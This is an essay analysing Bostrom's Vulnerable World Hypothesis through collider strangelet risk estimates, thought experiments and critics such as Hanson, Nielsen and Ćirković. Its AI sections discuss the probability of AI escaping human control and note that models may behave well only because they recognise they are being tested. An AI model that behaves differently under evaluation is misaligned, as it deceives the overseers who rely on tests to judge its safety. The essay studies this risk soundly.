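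Jaffe and colleagues answer that a loophole in the evidence does not make a strangelet any more likely, and that they rely mainly on theory. That is fair, but it was not their original position. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) recounts that in the first version of their paper they described an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after he objected. Even their revised limit of 1 in 100,000 allows for up to 60,000 expected deaths in a world of 6 billion people, though it is an upper limit and not an estimate. Kent calculates that the risk would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year to be consistent with radiation safety policy, even if the loss of future generations is ignored.

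### Does survival count as evidence?

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than the Moon's. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived so far. Even if cosmic disasters were very frequent, the few observers left would see a long history of survival on their own planet. Evidence from other planets and old stars largely avoids this problem, because people could still be alive to notice if one had been destroyed. But nobody could observe a collapse of the vacuum elsewhere, because it would spread at the speed of light and kill observers as it reached them.

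Tegmark and Bostrom tried to close this gap by considering when the Earth formed. If disasters were frequent, they reasoned, most observers would live on planets that formed early, yet the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They inferred that disasters strike a given planet less than about once in a billion years. Jaffe and colleagues' work suggested that natural collisions were at least a thousand times more likely than accelerators to cause a disaster, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

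Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that this inference fails. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is just as likely to last long enough for observers to evolve as one that forms early. The Earth's late formation would be informative only if the same disasters prevented planets from forming, which asteroids and strangelets would not do. Vacuum collapse arguably would, so the inference may still work for that danger. For strangelets, the evidence remains the survival of other planets and stars. Kent also notes that under cautious assumptions accelerators are only ten times less dangerous than nature, not a thousand times, which alone would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰.

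### When the safety argument is wrong

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this as an example of a general problem, which is that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

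P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds a risk of one in a million. This brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

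A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They count around 30 steps in the supernova argument, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 3 in 1,000 chance that the argument was flawed.

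The chance of disaster if the report is wrong is much harder to estimate, and the total risk depends heavily on it. If that chance were one in a million in the example, the total would be only about two in a billion. There is some reason to choose a low figure for strangelets, since an error in the lunar argument would leave the four conditions as unlikely as before, but Ord and colleagues would want an argument for any particular figure. Independent lines of argument also help, because all of them would have to fail. However, several of the theoretical arguments about strangelets rely on the same theory of quarks, which Jaffe and colleagues admit predicts complicated phenomena imperfectly.

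One objection is that an unknown error could just as easily mean the risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues reply that when the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any other figure would be higher.

Another objection is that their reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. A collider is different because physicists can describe how it might cause a disaster. Their reply leaves open how plausible such a mechanism must be before it deserves a full investigation.

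### Could anyone do the same calculation for AI?

Max Tegmark, now a prominent campaigner on AI safety, wants AI companies to follow the physicists' example and calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, The Guardian, 2025). He named it after Arthur Compton, who was said to have approved the first atomic test only once he knew the odds of igniting the atmosphere. Tegmark himself calculated a 90 per cent chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence.

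*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark wrote with three students, examines a scheme in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. If people take a risk every *τ* years, with a chance *p* of losing control each time, the chance of still being in control after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*). With a 1 per cent risk once a year, it falls to about 61 per cent after 50 years. So a small *p* may not be enough to keep people in control, and how often they took the risk would also matter.

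The historical precedent is weak, because Compton's figure, which the Compton constant is named after, may never have been calculated. Sources also disagree about its value. It is slightly less than one in three million in The Guardian, three in a million in Kent's account, and three in 100,000 in the paper by Tegmark and his students, so the largest is about 90 times the smallest. Kent could not see how anyone had calculated such a figure, since the report by Teller and his co-authors contains no probability. When he asked Hans Bethe in 2000, Bethe called the figure "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up.

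A calculation for AI would also lack most of the evidence and theory that supported the strangelet review. Cosmic rays had been causing collisions for billions of years, but nature has never produced a superintelligence. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not cover disasters that only human technology makes possible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak plausibility for most components of a loss of control, but describes the overall probability as indeterminate and the historical precedent as limited. There is also no established theory of how advanced AI behaves that could be used as the strangelet review used quark physics.

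Tests can partly fill the gap, but an AI model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, a problem that does not arise in experiments with gold nuclei. Some models already show signs of detecting when they are under evaluation.

Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents. This is possible for AI systems, which make many lesser mistakes, but not for a strangelet that either consumes the planet or does nothing. Those mistakes are useful evidence, though they might not reveal a fault that appears only in a much more capable system.

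### How large a risk is worth worrying about?

The estimated risks also differ in size. Ord and colleagues' correction matters most when the estimated risk is tiny. Someone who thought Tegmark's calculation of 90 per cent had an even chance of being flawed, and who would put the risk at 10 per cent if it were, would reach a combined figure of 50 per cent, so doubt about the argument would lower the estimate. The dispute about AI is therefore mostly about the main estimate, not a small remaining doubt. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

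The philosopher Huw Price thinks such disagreement is itself a reason for concern. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger* rather than with colliders. *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI. A skeptic would need to be extraordinarily confident to dismiss AI risk by that standard. To the objection that his principle would prohibit almost anything, Price replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny".

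Who makes the estimate also matters. In a 2008 blog post, "LA-602 vs. RHIC Review", the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared LA-602, the report by Teller and his co-authors, with the Brookhaven review. According to the blogger akkartik (2008), Yudkowsky saw LA-602 as genuine inquiry and the Brookhaven review as public relations, because he thought scientists who admit to any risk now endanger their field's funding. Yudkowsky concluded that an honest assessment would have to stay secret for fifty years.

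Secrecy is a doubtful remedy, and Teller and his co-authors could be frank partly because they were writing after the test. Kent's proposal is closer to the opposite of secrecy. Society would agree in advance on which risks are acceptable, and the debate would include experts with no stake in the experiment. This would suit AI better, since a company assessing its own model has at least as much reason to find it safe as a physicist has to approve a collider.

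### What type of vulnerability is AI?

*The dark side of scientific progress* (2023), an article in an Italian research foundation's FBK Magazine, gives artificial general intelligence as an example of Bostrom's Type-0, a technology with an unknown or poorly understood risk. It then calls the example flawed, because companies and countries that want to beat their competitors might relax their precautions and release unsafe systems, which would make the case Type-2a.

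Bostrom's coordination condition supports this second thought, because it limits Type-0 to cases where coordinated developers would also have gone ahead. The danger from AI is hardly hidden, since more than 33,000 people signed a 2023 open letter that called for a pause and warned of an "out-of-control race". If developers would accept a coordinated pause but would continue in a race, the resulting disaster would be Type-2a. The letter is only modest evidence that they would accept a pause, since calling for one is easier than keeping to it.

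Type-0 would still cover a flaw that coordinated developers also missed. Suppose they all agreed to wait until a system had passed a demanding set of tests, and it passed only because it recognized that it was being tested. They would all have approved it, and more cooperation would have helped only if it had also led to better tests.

Many accidents would be harder to classify. A race might leave developers too little time to find a flaw, much as fear of Germany complicates the classification of "Castle Bravissimo". The test would be whether they would have found the flaw if cooperation had given them more time. Coordinated developers might also knowingly accept a 5 per cent risk for enormous benefits, and then be unlucky. Such an accident fits neither type well, because the risk was not hidden and competition did not force them to take it.

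### Caution and its limits

The obvious remedy for Type-0 dangers is to check more carefully. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticizing the other's work. They also want others to repeat the calculations independently. Bostrom thinks risk assessment is of limited help because it reduces the danger only if someone acts on the result. It can even increase the danger by spreading knowledge of how to cause harm.

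An AI developer that found a hidden flaw could pause and warn the others. Since nobody in a Type-0 case wants the disaster, a convincing warning might stop them all. But the risk would then no longer be hidden, and any developer that doubted the warning or feared losing the race might continue, joining what Bostrom calls an "onrush of incautious actors". A delay at Brookhaven could have done much to prevent a disaster, because few laboratories can build such a collider. An AI developer has more competitors, so its caution might only delay a disaster unless the world had some way to stop the others.

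## How do the scenarios persuade, and how much can they prove?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980, while criticizing John Searle's Chinese Room, for a thought experiment that works by drawing out an intuitive judgement. In Searle's scenario, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle concluded that a computer running a program would not understand language either. Dennett first used the term as a criticism, but he later applied it to much of the most influential philosophy, including Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon. "They're not arguments, they're stories," he explains in "Intuition Pumps", a chapter of a book by John Brockman (1996). The scientist Michael Nielsen calls Bostrom's "easy nukes" an intuition pump, and the term also fits "safe first strike" and "surprising strangelets".

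Dennett took his test for such stories from Douglas Hofstadter, who advised readers to "turn all the knobs", meaning to vary the details and see whether the intuition still holds. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes Dennett and Hofstadter's 1981 warning to distrust a conclusion produced by the story's oversimplifications.

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) applies this method to the intuition that you would know if someone had swapped your color experiences overnight. He imagines two operations. One reverses the signals from your eyes, and the other changes only the memory links that let you compare today's colors with yesterday's. You would wake up equally startled after either, and could not tell which you had undergone. The intuition seemed secure only because the original story ignored memory.

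A review in Times Higher Education, *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking, by Daniel C. Dennett*, objects that the term "intuition pump" makes thought experiments sound like hunches, when many also appeal to conceptual truths and consistency. "Safe first strike" is partly of this kind. If the payoffs are as Bostrom describes and a government is frightened enough, it follows that attacking is the better bet. Readers rely on intuition to judge whether real leaders would be that frightened and whether they would act on that fear.

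### Varying the details

In "safe first strike", Bostrom keeps the leaders ordinary and changes only the technology. Since even cautious leaders would feel pressure to attack, the reader blames the incentive rather than malice.

Now suppose that the rivals are Finland and Sweden, with the same weapons. Each could destroy the other without suffering retaliation, but neither would expect an attack, so both would do better to wait and war seems unlikely. The technology therefore leads to disaster only when combined with suspicion, which Bostrom borrows from the Cold War. He can accept this, because he defines the vulnerability by the incentives that actors face. But it means that the same weapon could be disastrous for some rivals and not others.

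The American nuclear monopoly is also a rough historical variation on the "safe first strike" scenario. For four years after the Second World War, the Soviet Union could not have answered an atomic attack in kind, yet the United States did not launch one. This suggests that leaders do not strike just because they can. It is much weaker evidence about mutual fear, because the Soviet Union had no bomb for the United States to fear, and the small American arsenal could not have guaranteed a decisive victory.

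"Surprising strangelets" has no enemy or villain, and experts have checked the experiment, so only error can cause the disaster. If the physicists had known of a 1 per cent risk, the expected death toll in a world of 8 billion people would be 80 million, for an experiment that mainly produces knowledge. Coordinated governments would surely refuse to allow it, and a laboratory that went ahead would seem reckless rather than unlucky. The same 1 per cent risk is easier to excuse in "Castle Bravissimo", because the project's leaders feared that Hitler would get the bomb.

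The size of the accident matters too. If a strangelet could destroy only the laboratory, physicists would learn from the mistake and build the next machine differently. Engineers often rely on learning from failure in this way. Ordinary checking seems so inadequate in Bostrom's story because the first failure would destroy the Earth and leave no one to learn from it.

Bostrom also stipulates that the analysis was wrong. His story can therefore illustrate what a hidden flaw might do, but it provides no evidence of how common such flaws are. Ord and colleagues had to use other evidence for that, such as how often journals retract papers.

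Dennett thought that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality, and he dismissed examples that break the laws of nature. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, find throughout his work the related principle that philosophers should revise their intuitions in light of current science. "Safe first strike" does fairly well by this standard because the US Navy may once have been able to track Soviet submarines. "Surprising strangelets" might do badly, because if strange matter is unstable, the accident is physically impossible.

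But the idea of a hidden danger does not depend on strangelets. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses known chemistry to imagine a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use the oxygen to keep burning. Someone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sand alight, and the fire would spread across the planet. In Bostrom's terms, an innocent chemist who did this would reveal a Type-0 vulnerability. If the chemistry became widely known before anyone tried it, the danger would be Type-1, because any malicious person could start the fire.

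### From conceivable to likely

The scenarios support only the claim that a technology that would ruin humanity is conceivable. A reader may come away believing that humanity will probably invent one, but that also requires that such a technology is possible and that people are likely to find it. Whether it is possible depends on facts about the world, such as whether strange matter is stable or whether any sensor could find every submarine. Whether people will find it also depends on what they choose to research and how long they continue.

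The probability of finding such a technology is the probability that it exists multiplied by the probability of finding it if it does. With invented figures of 40 per cent and 50 per cent, the result is 20 per cent. Someone could accept every step of both scenarios and still think either probability is close to zero.

The urn image makes this gap easy to overlook. Bostrom writes that if there is a black ball and research continues, "we will eventually reach it". That would be true if people kept drawing blindly from a finite urn, but researchers can avoid some lines of work, and protective technologies may be developed first.

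Bostrom's stated position is more modest. He considers the hypothesis an open question that nobody should confidently reject, which is compatible with a probability of 20 per cent or 90 per cent. The scenarios give this position some support, since a coherent example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a black ball is impossible. Being confident that there is none would require knowing a great deal about technologies that nobody has thought of yet.

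Nielsen adds that a danger's apparent absurdity is poor evidence against it. Admiral William Leahy, the US military chief of staff at the end of the Second World War, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. He spoke as an expert in explosives and had taught physics and chemistry. But Leahy's mistake is a selected example, and a fair test would also count the alarming ideas that experts correctly dismissed, of which there must be many.

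Nielsen also proposes a rival, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which is roughly that people are extremely unlikely to develop capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. He sees a continuum between the two hypotheses. For most of his life he implicitly believed in a friendly world, and thought that science should advance aggressively, with limits only on plainly harmful applications. Taking Bostrom's hypothesis seriously has made him doubt that this principle should apply to basic science forever.

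### What survival so far can prove

One argument for a friendly world is that if it were easy to destroy, it would have been destroyed by now. Nielsen replies that natural processes produce arrangements of matter at random. Even in billions of years they can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, for instance, whereas someone who understood water well could look directly for a dangerous one. The argument is therefore much stronger for strangelets than for a weapon that only a designer would assemble, because cosmic rays have already caused collisions similar to those in particle accelerators.

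In 2025 Nielsen applied this thinking to superintelligence. He argues that the main danger is the power that comes from understanding nature deeply, whether or not the AI escapes control. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. An AI that discovered useful truths would likewise discover related dangerous ones, and he expects people to remove whatever safeguards its developers add. He therefore worries that much AI safety work speeds up progress without making the world less vulnerable.

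Nielsen's argument is about how fast people draw from the urn. AI could make finding a black ball much more likely, though it would not add one to the urn unless AI is itself the black ball. It might also find defenses sooner, and a well-designed AI might foresee a dangerous invention and decline to pursue it. Nielsen's argument depends on at least some people having powerful systems without such restraint. His main example, a cultist who asks an AI to design a virus, is closest to "easy nukes", but faster research could also help a state find submarines, or lead well-meaning scientists to an experiment whose risks they misjudge.

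The Cold War is a different kind of evidence, because people already had the means of devastation. In a note, Bostrom reports that scholars disagree about how lucky the superpowers were. One estimate, based on near misses, put the chance of avoiding nuclear war below 50 per cent. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis alone at between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller believed the danger was always very low.

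The absence of nuclear war favors Waltz and Mueller, but only modestly. Suppose the chance of avoiding war was 50 per cent on the pessimistic view and 95 per cent on the optimistic one. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely would lower the probability of the pessimistic view to about 34 per cent after learning that no war occurred. The selection effect that weakens the evidence from the Earth's survival is less of a problem here, because a nuclear war would probably have left people alive to ask the question.

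Bostrom says that "safe first strike" doesn't depend on this dispute, since the odds would have been worse in his scenario whether avoiding war in the real Cold War took a lot of luck or a little. How much worse they would have been depends on why there was no war. Waltz gave much of the credit to the fear of retaliation, which the scenario removes. Mueller thought that the major powers had little desire to fight another great war anyway. If he was right, the superpowers were a little more like Finland and Sweden than the scenario suggests.

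### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He has yet to see a data series that supports the belief, held by many people in technology, that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, poisons, germs, hacking or other means. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person acting alone could kill no more people than 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, one of Ord's co-authors on risk estimates, found that an index of weapons' lethality rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and heavier weapons need large support teams.

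These figures concern small groups, so they count mainly against "easy nukes". The relevant trend for "safe first strike" is in states' ability to find and destroy each other's weapons, and Bostrom cites evidence that this ability is improving. It is hard to say what trend would matter for "surprising strangelets", because one flawed analysis would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom could also reply that past trends are a poor guide to sudden discoveries. The atomic bomb, for example, would have been hard to predict from the explosives that existed before 1945. But the more he relied on that reply, the less any evidence could count against his hypothesis.

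Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that unlikely but extreme scenarios may be a poor basis for policy. Someone who dislikes strong global governance can invent scenarios too, such as a world government that turns tyrannical and can never be removed. Weighing one set of extreme possibilities against the other may be very hard. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance because he considers them already well known. Hanson thinks anyone looking for new advantages in the far future should look equally hard for new drawbacks.

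Bostrom defends his argument as one consideration, not a final verdict. A commenter discussing *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes his statement that the case for surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional to the probability" that the hypothesis is true. This answers the charge that he simply recommends a world government. But the scenarios do not establish that probability, so they cannot settle how much weight his argument should have against Hanson's concerns.

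### Looking inside the urn

Milan Ćirković's peer-reviewed reply, *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, accepts the urn as a device for philosophical thought experiments but considers it a very crude model of real technology. He also says luck is notoriously difficult to prove. He wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which others, so that societies can recognize the dangerous ones and leave them in the urn, instead of waiting for a black ball and then controlling who uses it. He compares this to the work of a good car mechanic, who needs to know how the parts fit together and which are likely to fail, but not every detail of every part. He answers the objection that technology is too complicated to map by saying that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible, including a flight from New York to Paris.

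Ćirković exaggerates when he says that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random. Besides giving the balls in his urn textures, Bostrom ties some together with strings, so that pulling out one drags out others, and makes the urn tubular, because some technologies must come before others. He also recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which requires some knowledge of what is coming.

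A map would help more with "safe first strike" than with "surprising strangelets". Strategists can foresee that better submarine tracking would weaken deterrence, so a map could mark it as dangerous. The map would probably mark the collider as safe, because the physicists who drew it would rely on the same flawed analysis. A detailed map might also show malicious people where to look. Nielsen suspects that merely naming a danger can help bring it about, and thinks early warnings about AI inspired several founders of leading AI companies.

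### What retelling does to the scenarios

In their Aeon essay, Bostrom and van der Merwe keep the mutual fear in "safe first strike" but leave out the submarines, fragile warheads and undetectable launches. They imagine only "some technology" that destroys an enemy before it can respond. This makes the story easier to follow but harder to check, because a reader can no longer ask whether each technical change is plausible. They add that the weapons might be easy to hide. That would make disarmament impossible to verify, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that global governance makes the solution "almost trivial".

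The essay omits Type-0 completely, and the original paper leaves it out of its abstract and conclusion. One likely reason is that both focus on policing and global governance, which are poorly suited to hidden dangers. The essay also defines a black ball as a technology that "invariably" destroys its inventors, while the paper's definition is "invariably or by default". The essay's version is more pessimistic because it leaves no room for a civilization to save itself by changing how it is governed.

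Hanson's summary, based on the 2018 working paper, illustrates the accidental type with a nuclear explosion that ignites the atmosphere. This is a natural choice, because physicists worried about it and readers can understand it without knowing about quarks. But Bostrom considered this example impure because of the race with Germany, and a reader who knows only this version could easily conclude that ending the race would have removed the danger.

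Journalists have tended to be more interested in the remedies. The Next Web (2019) reproduced Bostrom's four theoretical ways to stabilize the world and joked that "all we need to do" is stop Google, agree on morality, watch everyone and set up a world government. But it noted that he was not endorsing the hypothesis as correct. Bostrom thinks the first two of the four, restricting technology and changing people's motives, have only limited promise.
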